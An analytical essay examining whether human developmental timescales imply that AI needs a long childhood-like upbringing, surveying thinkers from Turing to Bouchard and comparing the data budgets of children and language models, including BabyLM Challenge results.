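# How arguments from human developmental timescales fared against actual AI progress

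## What the argument says and what it depends on

People take about twenty years to become competent adults, and others care for them for most of that time. The developmental argument is that machines therefore also need long, socially supported learning, like a human childhood, before they can have general agency. General agency is the ability to pursue goals competently across many unfamiliar situations, over long periods, with little help. The comparison of machines with children goes back at least to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, and in the 2020s some sceptics have used it against forecasts that machines with general agency will arrive soon.

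### Premises and conclusion

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human beings are the only known case of general agency.
2. A human being needs about twenty years of guided experience to acquire it.
3. A machine would need something similar.
4. So general agency cannot arrive soon after someone finds the right learning algorithm, because an upbringing has to come in between.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) stated these premises unusually fully in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. They considered AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which is a higher bar than general agency. They wrote that people learn almost everything important by trying things one after another in real time, and take about thirty years to learn complex skilled work this way. Nobody, they argued, would expect a child raised strapped to a chair, with only films, sounds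 and tastes to learn from, to stand up and leave for college. If machines had to learn as people do, algorithms and hardware that were ready by 2043 would not produce working chemists and lawyers until 2073.

The first premise supports the argument less than it seems to, because one case shows that a route exists but is very little evidence about whether there are others. Humans are the only member of the reference class, the set of past cases that forecasters treat as similar. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add that the human figure may be close to a minimum, because evolution has strongly favored faster development and people still take many times longer to grow up than almost any other animal. But that pressure acted on animals that each had to grow a body and learn from a single stream of experience, so machines may be able to develop faster.

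The argument also depends on a premise that the list leaves out, that a machine must start learning from scratch when the algorithm appears and cannot take over what people or earlier machines have already learned. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe a partial exception. Once one machine has reached the level of a high-school graduate, engineers can copy it and have the copies study different subjects in parallel. Even a sound version of the argument therefore implies a delay for the first machine's upbringing, not a separate one for each machine.

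### What could carry the twenty years over to machines

The argument now depends on its third premise. The human figure applies to machines only if some constraint on human learning also applies to other kinds of learner. There are five candidates for this constraint.

The simplest possibility is that general agency takes a certain amount of data or experience, however a learner gets it. The relevant measure is then sample efficiency, meaning how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

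Real-time practice is a separate constraint. Some experience cannot be split among parallel learners because each step depends on the result of the last. In an example from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, an AI chef cannot bake a hundred soufflés one by one, refining its technique after each, any faster than a human chef can, because a faster computer does not shorten the baking time. A blind search over ingredient ratios, however, could be split among a hundred ovens.

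A learner may also need other people, not just the facts they know. Social scaffolding is the help, correction and shared activity that others provide to a learner, and it happens at the speed of human conversation. For example, a new employee learning to restock shelves cannot listen to a manager's explanation and ask questions about it at the same time.

Learning in unfamiliar situations and sustained work are instead on the list because childhood produces them. An adult can walk into a strange workplace and figure out what to do, then stay with a project for months and be better at the job by the end. A supporter of the argument can hold that only a long upbringing gives a learner these abilities, and that a machine without them is missing that upbringing. The hard part of sustained work is continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without the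 loss of earlier skills. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describing how he co-writes an essay with a language model. The model begins to make good suggestions after several rewritten paragraphs, but it loses what it learned about Patel's style when the session ends.

These constraints can hold separately. A machine might need a vast amount of data but no real-time practice, or the reverse. The argument depends on only one of them holding, as long as that one takes years to meet and developers can't get around it.

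### Three measures of "long"

Whether a constraint adds years depends on what "long" means, because a learner can need a lot of data, calendar time or computation. Suppose a human apprentice masters a trade in 5,000 attempts of one hour each. A machine that learns a hundred times less efficiently needs 500,000 attempts, but 10,000 copies of it share the work and pool what they learn. Each attempt takes a tenth of the computation that a brain performs in an hour.

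| | Apprentice, 40 hours a week | Machine, 10,000 copies at once | Machine, one attempt after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data (attempts) | 5,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Calendar time | 2.4 years | about 2 days | 57 years |
| Computation (hours of brain activity) | 5,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The machine needs a hundred times as much data as the apprentice and ten times as much computation, but with its copies it finishes in about two days. The right-hand column shows the same learner when each attempt depends on the one before. The copies then don't help, and training takes 57 years, longer than a career. A simulator that runs a thousand times faster than real life would cut this to three weeks.

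The developmental argument draws a conclusion about calendar time. A great need for data implies a late date only if there is also a reason why the data cannot be gathered in parallel or faster than real time. Parallel practice has a drawback, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note, because many copies act before any of them benefits from a correction. It takes less calendar time but more total experience. Computation affects the date separately, through the price and supply of hardware.

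### How developers make a current model

A current language model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. The connections between units have strengths called weights, or parameters, which start as random numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict a huge body of text and other data. It reads text as tokens, usually words or parts of words, and guesses each next token. When a guess is wrong, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that this process lets the network learn patterns that no programmer wrote into it.

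Developers then use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to improve reasoning and action. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker identifies the successful attempts, and training makes similar attempts more probable. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), treats this as manufacturing data, since the developer spends computation to find good solutions and then trains the model to predict them. The model must have some chance of success at the outset, or there is nothing to reward. In a review of the year quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called reinforcement learning with automatic checking the major new stage of 2025. Models trained on mathematics and coding puzzles developed strategies such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. According to Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, the later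 stages still depend on pretraining.

When people use the model, its weights ordinarily stay fixed, but it can still learn a task from material in the current session, which researchers call in-context learning. The Stanford AI Lab points out in an explainer that this is odd, because developers trained the model to predict the next token, not to learn from examples.

### Which stage is the childhood?

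To apply the twenty years to such a system, one has to decide which stage corresponds to a childhood. Researchers disagree about this.

One answer is that a model's equivalent of childhood happens while it is being used, after training. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, compares gradient descent to evolution and in-context learning to human learning. Evolution compressed the experience of countless ancestors into DNA, much as pretraining compresses a mass of text into weights. Both take in new information slowly and can lose old abilities in the process. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2026), in *Predictability Shapes Adaptation*, similarly liken changes to the weights to genetic evolution, and in-context learning to plasticity, the capacity of one genotype to express different traits within a lifetime. If this is right, the huge resources used in training have no bearing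 on the length of a childhood. The learning that corresponds to growing up lasts as long as a session, and the question becomes whether a session can do what a childhood does. Buckman concedes that the analogy is weak in two places, since language models have more parameters than human DNA has room for, and a model at the start of a session is far more advanced than a newborn.

Patel uses the size of the genome to argue for the opposite mapping. The human genome is about three gigabytes, of which 1 or 2 per cent codes for proteins, whereas the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so the genome is too small to contain a trained network. On this view, evolution found something closer to the settings of the learning process and its loss functions, the measures of error that training tries to reduce. The equivalent of parameter training happens within a lifetime. The neuroscientist Adam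 Marblestone suggested in an interview with Patel that evolution may have built many loss functions for different brain areas and switched them on at different stages of development, which would amount to an inborn curriculum. Pretraining then corresponds to childhood. Measured in tokens, it is an enormously long childhood, but in calendar time it lasts as long as the training run.

The size comparison is less decisive than it looks because, as a reader of Buckman's essay replied, standard network designs inflate parameter counts, and the part of a network that its performance depends on may be much smaller. Another kind of support for treating pretraining as childhood is that the two resemble each other. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) likens the course of pretraining to the way a child acquires language, but *On the use of foundation models in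 cognitive science* (2026) rightly cautions that two learning curves can look alike without sharing a mechanism.

Karpathy and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, both prefer something in between. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point with a lot built in. Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining both fills the network with facts, which may even get in the way, and builds the internal machinery for in-context learning. Amodei, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), placed pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between evolution and on-the-spot human learning, and in-context learning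 between long-term and short-term human learning. People get many of their priors, the things a learner assumes or knows before it meets a task, from evolution, whereas a model starts from random weights and has to get them from training. If Amodei is right, no stage of a model's training corresponds to childhood, so the twenty-year figure has no definite counterpart there.

Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* adds culture to the contrast between evolution and lifetime learning. Each generation passes on part of what it has learned, so the next learns from better material. Much of that inheritance is in human writing. A model trained on that writing draws from the start on what many people have learned, which casts doubt on the unstated premise that its development starts from zero.

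### A strong claim and a weak one

People who cite human development against early forecasts may be making a strong claim, that no machine will have general agency without long, socially supported learning, or a weak one, that current systems learn less efficiently than people do. The weak claim can be true even if the strong one is false, and it does not imply a delay.

Patel holds the weak claim, comparing a model's training to a person needing a couple of decades of courses, hundreds of professors and millions of exercises to learn how to polish a Word document. But Patel also questions whether this inefficiency matters commercially. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would grow old long before finishing. A machine can take in the material faster than any person could, and its maker can spread the cost over billions of sessions.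 Amodei similarly told Patel that the difference in sample efficiency is a puzzle but probably does not matter.

Inefficient learning would matter for work that involves problems far from anything in the training data. Patel thinks some jobs, including software engineering, present such problems daily, and general agency includes those jobs by definition. A sceptic who argues that inefficient learning will delay general agency therefore also has to claim that developers cannot supply the relevant experience in advance.

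A view between the two claims is that a machine needs something a childhood provides, but not the years it takes. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, contrast "scaling up" with "growing up". Children first acquire core knowledge, a basic grasp of objects, number, space and other people, and build harder skills on top of it. They argue that language models lack this foundation, but they find nothing in the architecture that would prevent models from having it. They propose to supply it with large amounts of synthetic training data.

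Although Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are firm about 2073, they do not quite make the strong claim either. They give developers a 40 per cent chance of finding a way around human-speed sequential learning, given the right algorithms. The substitutes they name are simulated tasks, vast recordings of people at work, and many agents that practise in parallel and update one shared model. They argue that an upbringing is the only route anyone has seen work, so the strength of their argument depends on how well those substitutes perform.

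## Who has made the argument, from Turing to the 2020s

### Turing's child machine

The idea that a machine would need an upbringing is older than the field of artificial intelligence, and Alan Turing was one of the first people to hold it. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he argued that an isolated man develops no intellectual power. Turing wrote that a man has to live among other people and absorb their techniques for the first twenty years of his life, after which he may make a few discoveries and pass them on. He concluded that the search for new techniques is the work of the whole human community, an idea on which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich later built a theory of human success. Turing's report already contained two parts of the argument from developmental timescales, the twenty years and the dependence on other people, but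 he was optimistic about intelligent machines and did not infer that they were far off.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) turned the idea into a plan for building a machine that an interrogator could not tell from a person in typed conversation. Programming an adult mind by hand looked too slow. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish if they threw nothing away. He proposed to program a child's mind instead and educate it. He thought a child's brain might be like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and so be easy to program. As a first approximation, he assumed that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

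That assumption concerns the amount of work in the schooling rather than the number of years. Turing noted that the parts of a 1950 computer ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but he treated the extra speed as a margin of safety, not as a way to shorten the schooling. He also did not discuss whether the teacher, whom a faster machine would not speed up, would limit the pace.

Turing expected the experiment to be possible by the end of the century. That left fifty years, enough time for a twenty-year education, but he also expected the first child machines to be poor pupils. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another, much as natural selection acts on mutations. At twenty years per pupil, there would have been time for only two attempts before 2000, so the plan needs a teacher who can spot a bad pupil early or teach several at once.

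Turing made two other points in the paper that bear on later versions of the argument. He pointed out that a pupil who learns only from rewards and punishments receives no more information than the number of signals. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would take many blows to learn it. The teacher therefore needs a richer channel, such as language. Turing also thought a machine could do without legs or eyes. His example was Helen Keller, deaf and blind from early childhood, who showed that education can work as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

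Turing used the human child to estimate how much effort it would take to educate a machine. The same premise supports a sceptical argument only if one measures that effort in years and treats it as a minimum.

### Experience that cannot be compressed

Ana Alvarado, a character in Chiang's (2010) novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, takes both of those steps. A former zookeeper, she spends years raising Jax, one of the "digients", software creatures that a company sells as pets for customers to teach. She then tries to interest a firm that wants superhuman AI, but one of its researchers objects that the first generation of digients took so long to raise that the platform they run on is now obsolete. Ana fails to win the firm over and concludes that it wants something impossible. She thinks the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to create, because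 "experience is algorithmically incompressible".

The phrase has an exact meaning in mathematics. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints *x*, and *x* is incompressible if *K*(*x*) is at least the length of *x*. Time plays no part in this definition. A random string of a million digits is almost certainly close to incompressible, yet a computer can copy it in a fraction of a second. If experience were incompressible in this sense, a machine would need all of it but could still take it in quickly, or in parallel. Ana needs a different claim, that each stage of a life depends on the one before and no procedure reaches the end in fewer steps, though even that would not settle how long each step takes.

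In the story, the delay comes instead from the need for human company. The company runs newborn digients at high speed, so that the months they need to learn to see and move pass in about a week. It switches them to real time when they start learning language and social behaviour from human trainers. Staff in America, Australia and England teach them around the clock. Ana suggests to the firm that a large enough population of digients could one day do without people and run at high speed, though she is far from sure that this would produce geniuses. She also grants that anyone could copy a grown digient without limit, an exception that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders later made for real machines.

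Chiang's story is not evidence about real machines, because Chiang invented the digients and could make them learn at whatever speed the plot required. A character's thought is also not the author's forecast. Ana's line about the twenty years has nonetheless been quoted in philosophy. Stinson's *Raising an AI Teenager* argues that bigger datasets and faster processors alone are unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine whose intelligence is as broad as a person's. Some researchers think such a machine would need the guided, active learning that children get from toys and caregivers, and Stinson ends the case for this with Ana's line. The quotation illustrates the view, but the support for it has to come from other arguments, such as the claim that machines must learn about causes by handling objects.

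### Bodies and cultures

Ana never explains why experience resists compression, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had offered an explanation decades earlier. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired him as a consultant in 1964, and he later expanded his critical report on AI into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (Fjelland, 2020) summarizes and defends his argument. Much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to state it. A cyclist, for example, stays upright by steering through a series of small curves but could not give the formula relating the curves to speed. Programmers at the time wrote rules by hand, so they could not include rules that experts were unable to state. Dreyfus concluded that a computer could never become intelligent, because it lacks a body, a childhood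 and a share in the practices of a culture.

Tacit knowledge was a good objection to hand-written rules, but neural networks learn from examples, so nobody has to state the rules. Fjelland concedes that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, can handle tacit knowledge. He replies that it does so only in an idealised world, unlike the one people live in.

Dreyfus also predicted, wrongly, that no computer would beat a grandmaster at chess. As the sociologist Harry Collins recalls in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Dreyfus reasoned that grandmasters see the board as a whole, while programs search a tree of moves that soon grows too large for any machine to search. Searching a little further ahead turned out to be enough. Collins defends Dreyfus, saying he relied on what people then knew about both kinds of player. That is fair, but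 even if Dreyfus was right about how grandmasters play, he was wrong about what a machine needs to beat one.

Fjelland goes on to argue that AGI is impossible in principle while computers "do not grow up, belong to a culture, and act in the world". Most of his argument is about acting. Correlation is symmetrical, so it cannot show whether A causes B or B causes A. To find out, someone has to change one and watch what happens to the other. The physician John Snow did this in London around 1850, when he sealed a water pump that he suspected of spreading cholera. Fjelland infers that computers cannot handle causality because they cannot intervene in the world.

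This argument supports letting a machine act, but it gives no reason to think the machine needs a childhood or any particular length of time. It also has less force against reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and observes the result, if only in a simulation or on a computer. And people get most of their causal knowledge second-hand, as readers do when they learn about Snow's pump.

Fjelland argues that understanding people takes shared experience of the world, using an example from the writer Theodore Roszak. A skilled psychiatrist treats terrified patients who are prisoners in Buchenwald, the Nazi concentration camp, and they all get worse. Without knowing where they are, no one could understand the patients from their brain chemistry. Fjelland is right that the context is essential here, but the reader learns it from a sentence of text, and a language model would learn it the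 same way.

Fjelland names two tests that he thinks computers cannot pass. One, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie, is to answer causal questions as easily as a three-year-old. The other is Turing's conversation game. Fjelland asked Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot, whose hand he would be holding if he shook Mitsuku's. Mitsuku answered correctly and called the question dumb, but could not explain why, which any child could do. Current language models can explain it easily. A defender of Fjelland's thesis can still say that these models do not really understand, but must then accept that conversation was never a test of the thesis.

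### Families

Collins (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence, language and the net*, agrees with Dreyfus that machines lack something social, but disagrees that they need much of a body, since physical disability does not make people less intelligent. Collins argues that a machine needs to share in social life, which it can do through language. Turing made a similar point about Helen Keller, but Collins draws a sceptical conclusion from it.

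Collins developed the view in *Artifictional intelligence* (2018). Its two central propositions appear on Conversational Leadership's web page *Against Humanity's Surrender to Computers*. The first is that a computer must participate fully in ordinary human society before it can combine fluent language, success in a severe Turing test and complete human-like intelligence. The second is that incremental progress with current techniques will not embed a computer in society. Language models have since become fluent without an upbringing in society. This shows that fluency alone does not require embedding, but it doesn't strictly refute Collins, because his first proposition is about fluency together with full human-like intelligence.

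By 2024 Collins had revised the claim, arguing that language models come nearer to socialisation than any earlier AI because they pick up language from the way people use it. He divides human socialisation into three stages. People learn spoken language and moral concepts in the family, written language and early technical ideas at school, and specialist skills in higher education or an apprenticeship. A language model misses the family stage and starts most of the way through the school stage.

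Collins speculates that babies acquire the idea of truth when the same few people call the same thing by the same name every time. A model trained on the internet is exposed to every opinion at once, which he thinks explains why an early version of ChatGPT credited him with books he had not written. In his view, consciousness would not help, since a newborn who could miraculously read, but had only the internet to learn from, would form no stable picture of the world either. Developers try to compensate later with human feedback, which Collins calls retrospective socialisation. He argues that if a machine is to have a human-like moral compass, a regular family will have to bring it up, much as researchers once tried to teach language to the chimpanzees Washoe and Nim Chimpsky.

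This claim is much narrower than the one in the 2018 book. It concerns truthfulness and moral judgement, and a machine could be highly capable while lacking both. The missing stage covers roughly the years before school, so even a real-time upbringing would take far less than twenty years. Collins adds that a machine would first have to understand speech and recognise objects, which he no longer considers out of reach.

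A referee told Collins that the paper was out of date before publication, because a newer ChatGPT had not made up the books. He replied that it is useful for critics to say that machines will "never" do something unless some condition is met, since everyone learns when the critics turn out to be wrong. But people can only learn from a failed prediction if the critic has said beforehand what would prove it wrong.

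### Children as a yardstick

In 1993 the roboticist Rodney Brooks and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began work on Cog, a humanoid robot with a head, arms and torso. They thought that human-like intelligence would require a human-like body and something like a childhood, with skills that develop in stages and interaction with people. When the project ended about ten years later, Cog could follow faces and reach for objects, but its abilities were nowhere near those of a young child. This is weak evidence in either direction, because 1990s hardware could have made Cog fail even if the approach was right, and its failure cannot show that the approach is necessary.

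Brooks later set goals for the field in terms of children's ages. He wanted machines with the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. The ages describe how well a machine should perform, not how long it takes to train. Machines also need not reach the goals in the human order; for example, language models were writing essays while robots still struggled with objects that a six-year-old handles easily.

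### Slow learning without a missing childhood

The most exact forecast in this tradition comes from *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000. Later that month, Bouchard added that the chance of AGI before the end of 2034 was less than 1 in 5,000. Bouchard argued, without appealing to human upbringing, that general intelligence requires fast learning from little data and that current systems learn slowly.

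The main example is AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It first learned from records of human games and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. Bouchard compares this with a professional who plays sixteen hours a day from birth to the age of 35, a deliberate overestimate that comes to 23 years of practice. On these figures, AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much play as a person, though it finished in weeks because it played many games in parallel. By itself, the comparison supports only the weak claim, that current systems learn less efficiently than people do.

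Bouchard sees that this is not enough and also argues that developers cannot make up the difference with more data and computation. One reason is the electricity required. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that scaling up reinforcement learning for language models by as much again as developers already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. This is a problem for only one way of using computation, though, and better training methods could get around it. Another reason is that the data often do not exist. For instance, hardly any recordings of psychotherapy sessions are available, and even human students of therapy suffer from the shortage.

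The most interesting reason is that conditions change after a system is deployed. Some top StarCraft players suspect AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the few hundred people at its level played it repeatedly and learned to beat it, while the program stayed the same. Bouchard thinks most human work is similar, because conditions keep shifting and a worker has to adapt from a handful of cases. If so, vast experience before deployment is a poor substitute for learning quickly afterwards. This is a serious argument, but it depends on how well a system can learn within a session, and AlphaStar provides little evidence about that.

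Bouchard also wrote in the post that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any scientific or academic field, and doubted that a million times more data and computation would change this. That claim has since failed, because AI systems proved open conjectures in mathematics in 2026.

Even if all of Bouchard's reasons held, they would not be enough to justify so low a probability. Bouchard says in a footnote that nobody knows when machines will learn from video as well as they learn from text, which the post treats as a requirement for AGI. That uncertainty is a reason to spread probability over many years, including the near ones. If the missing breakthrough were equally likely in any year, a chance below 1 in 1,000 over seven years would imply an average wait of more than 7,000 years.

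A very low figure makes more sense if developers have to solve several separate problems. A follow-up post, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists six: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. If each had a 32 per cent chance of being solved by the end of 2032, and the problems were independent, the chance of solving all six would be 0.32⁶, or about 1 in 1,000. Bouchard does not derive the number this way, and the problems are not independent. A system that generalised better would need less data and would probably make fewer mistakes. In the extreme case, where one advance solves all six, the chance stays at 32 per cent.

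### What would count against each version

Bouchard is the only one of these writers who attaches a probability to a date. His forecast depends partly on his definition of AGI, which would exclude a system that did every job well after enormous training but learned new things slowly. Dreyfus's general thesis is too loose to test unless "intelligence" means some particular performance, as it did for chess. Collins's 2018 propositions are similarly loose, since people could disagree endlessly about whether a model that talks with millions of them every day is "fully embedded" in society. Fjelland's tests are clear enough, but his phrase "in the world" is vague, and a defender can appeal to it whenever a machine passes. The table gives the most testable reading of each version and marks whether it makes the strong claim, that machines need a long upbringing, or only the weak one about inefficient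 learning.

| Author and date | Constraint relied on | Strong or weak claim | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1948 and 1950 | Upbringing among people; amount of teaching | Neither, as he assumed child-like teaching but expected success by 2000 | A machine that becomes competent with far less teaching than a child |
| Dreyfus, 1972 | A body, a childhood and a culture | Strong | Expert performance across many fields by a machine with none of them |
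| Brooks, from 1993 | A body, staged development and contact with people | Close to strong, but with no fixed length of time | General agency in a system that never had a body |
| Chiang, 2010 | Real-time experience among people | Strong, but a character's thought and not a forecast | None for the story; for Stinson's use of it, adult common sense after much less than twenty years of training |
| Collins, 2018 | Full embedding in human society | Strong | A severe Turing test passed by a machine that learned only from stored text |
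| Fjelland, 2020 | Growing up, culture and action in the world | Strong | Success at the causal test and the full Turing test without a childhood |
| Collins, 2024 | Early upbringing in a family | Strong for moral judgement only | Reliable truthfulness and moral judgement without such an upbringing |
| Bouchard, 2025 | Sample efficiency and learning in new situations | Weak, plus the claim that scaling cannot compensate | AGI before the end of 2032, or a system that adapts to new work from as few cases as a person |

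## How much data children and models learn from

The amount of experience is the easiest of the five constraints to measure, because people and language models both learn from words, which researchers can count. Models clearly learn from far more words than people do. But they may not need that many, since developers keep adding text as long as it improves the result. To find out how many a model needs, researchers have had to train some on no more words than a child hears.

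### The arithmetic

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over sixteen waking hours a day, that is 32,000 words a day, 11.7 million a year and 210 million by age eighteen. Patel rounds this to 200 million tokens, treating a word as one token. He estimates that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, learns from tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. Patel's description of the gap as close to a million-fold therefore applies to the upper part of his range.

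The psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated upper and lower bounds instead. His upper bound for speech is about a million words a month, which matches Patel's rate at about 480 waking hours a month. That gives 60 million words by age five and about 200 million by twenty. Reading two or three books a week adds roughly ten million words a year, which could bring the total at twenty to 400 million. His lower bound, for children who hear little language, is about 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by five and 30 million by twenty if they do not read. Frank compared these figures with models trained on 500 billion to a few trillion tokens and found that the models' training data was 1,000 to 100,000 times larger.

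Patel's gap is wider mainly because training sets have grown. Many companies keep the size of theirs secret, so documented sizes are a better basis for the calculation. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its competitor Moonshot trained a model on 15.5 trillion the year before, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). The table shows these totals, and the 500 billion tokens Frank gives for OpenAI's GPT-3, divided by his word counts.

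| Learner | Words heard or read | GPT-3 (2020) | Kimi K2 (2025) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 5, little language at home | 6 million | 83,000 times | 2.6 million times | 5.5 million times |
| Age 5, much language at home | 60 million | 8,300 times | 260,000 times | 550,000 times |
| Age 20, little language, no reading | 30 million | 17,000 times | 520,000 times | 1.1 million times |
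| Age 20, much language | 200 million | 2,500 times | 78,000 times | 165,000 times |
| Age 20, much language and two or three books a week | 400 million | 1,250 times | 39,000 times | 83,000 times |

The choice of person can change the ratio by a factor of nearly seventy, and so can the choice of model. With a 2026 training set, Frank's estimate of three to five orders of magnitude becomes roughly five to seven. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimates that language training sets grow by a factor of 3.7 each year. The amount of language children hear has not grown, so the ratio rises whenever developers add text, whether or not the extra text was necessary.

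The unit of counting matters much less. One Korean-capable model learned from 12.5 trillion tokens, and *Motif 3* (2026) explains that other tokenizers would have split the same text into more than 15 trillion. A difference of a fifth is negligible beside a factor of 100,000.

The content of the text is a bigger problem. Motif 3's training set includes program code, mathematics and several languages, and a child who grows up with one language meets hardly any of this. A fair comparison would exclude this material, but developers seldom publish the proportions. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 open models. In the group whose developers had released the weights but little else, 23 of 27 entries gave the size of the training set. Only two gave an adequate breakdown by language, and none did so by subject or type of text.

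### Counting what children see and hear

Children also learn from sights, sounds and touch, which a word count leaves out. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood if sensory information is included. DeepSeek's training set is 3,300 times as large as 10 billion tokens and 330 times as large as 100 billion. The factor was 165,000 when only words were counted, so including sensory information removes roughly a third to a half of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude.

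The result also depends on how one counts sensory information, which has no natural unit. Eighteen years contain about 380 million waking seconds, so 10 to 100 billion tokens works out to 26 to 260 tokens a second. To close the gap, one would have to count each waking second as about 87,000 tokens. Dividing up the visual field finely enough could produce that number, but most of those tokens would be redundant because a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Patel doubts that sensory data explain human intelligence, since blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else.

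All these ratios are flawed measures of sample efficiency because they compare learners with different skills. No twenty-year-old knows as much law, chemistry and programming as a frontier model, while a child of eight can do things that some models trained on a trillion tokens could not. Frank adds that researchers also test them differently, usually giving children simple tasks with plenty of help and giving models complex reasoning problems. A fairer comparison would give each learner the same amount of data and see what it can do with it.

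### A competition on a child's budget

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition begun in 2023, does roughly this. Teams train language models on at most 100 million words in the "Strict" track and 10 million in "Strict-Small". At Frank's upper rate, a child hears 10 million words in ten months and 100 million in a little over eight years. At his lower rate, even 10 million words would take more than eight years.

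The organizers supply a corpus for teams that want one. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 100-million-word version contains 29 million words of conversation with children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles. Most of the rest comes from Simple English Wikipedia and recorded dialogue between adults. Teams may use other text instead, and the winners often have. The 2024 winner took a third of its words from the BabyLM corpus, a third from educational web pages and a third from Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by another language model. Only about a tenth of the winner's data was speech to children. Models in the challenge therefore learn from about as many words as a child does, but often from different kinds of language, and text from a large model may pass on some of what that model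 learned from trillions of words.

The best-known test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". The model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Other tests measure basic knowledge of the world, or whether a model can keep track of what is in a box after someone has moved things around. Teams train the model further on each task in (Super)GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, before testing it on that task.

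In 2025 the organizers added tests of how closely models resemble people. One checks whether people read more slowly the words to which a model assigns low probability. Another compares the order in which models and children learn words. A third compares models' and people's preferences for the past tense of an invented verb, such as "veeded" or "ved" for "veed".

### What won

The most successful entries changed the network or its training task. Teams that used a design called LTG-BERT won the first round, and *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports that their models outperformed others trained on trillions of words. BERT-style models learn by filling in hidden words, using the text on both sides of the gap, whereas GPT-style models predict each word only from what comes before. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, trained on both tasks.

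Teams in those two rounds could repeat their data without limit, and in 2024 the models trained for more passes did better. In 2025 the organizers capped total exposure at 100 million words in Strict-Small and 1 billion in the other tracks, which usually means ten passes. They thought that dozens or hundreds of repetitions were unlike anything a child experiences, and that unlimited repetition favored teams with more computers. Ten passes is still generous, because 1 billion words is five times what Patel's adult has heard and read. The organizers defend allowing repetition by saying that people can go back over their memories, but Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, object that this assumes a lot about how children learn grammar.

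Progress under the new limit was small. In the Strict track, GPT-BERT, which the organizers retrained as a baseline, averaged up to 63.0 on the language tests. The winning entry, a model trained to restore text with varying amounts hidden, scored lower, at 58.4. In the Strict-Small track, the winner scored 58.3, one point above the best baseline, by concentrating its training on the words it predicted least accurately.

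The 2025 round also introduced an "Interaction" track, where a student model could learn from a larger teacher model as well as from text. The teacher could correct or grade the student's writing, but the student had no access to the teacher's weights or probabilities. In the winning entry, the student completed a story, a Llama model from Meta graded it for coherence, readability and creativity, and reinforcement learning made highly graded completions more probable. That entry scored 54.4, well below GPT-BERT. Two of the organizers' own models allow a closer comparison because both used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The one trained on text alone scored 55.4, and the one with a teacher to correct its sentences scored 54.1.

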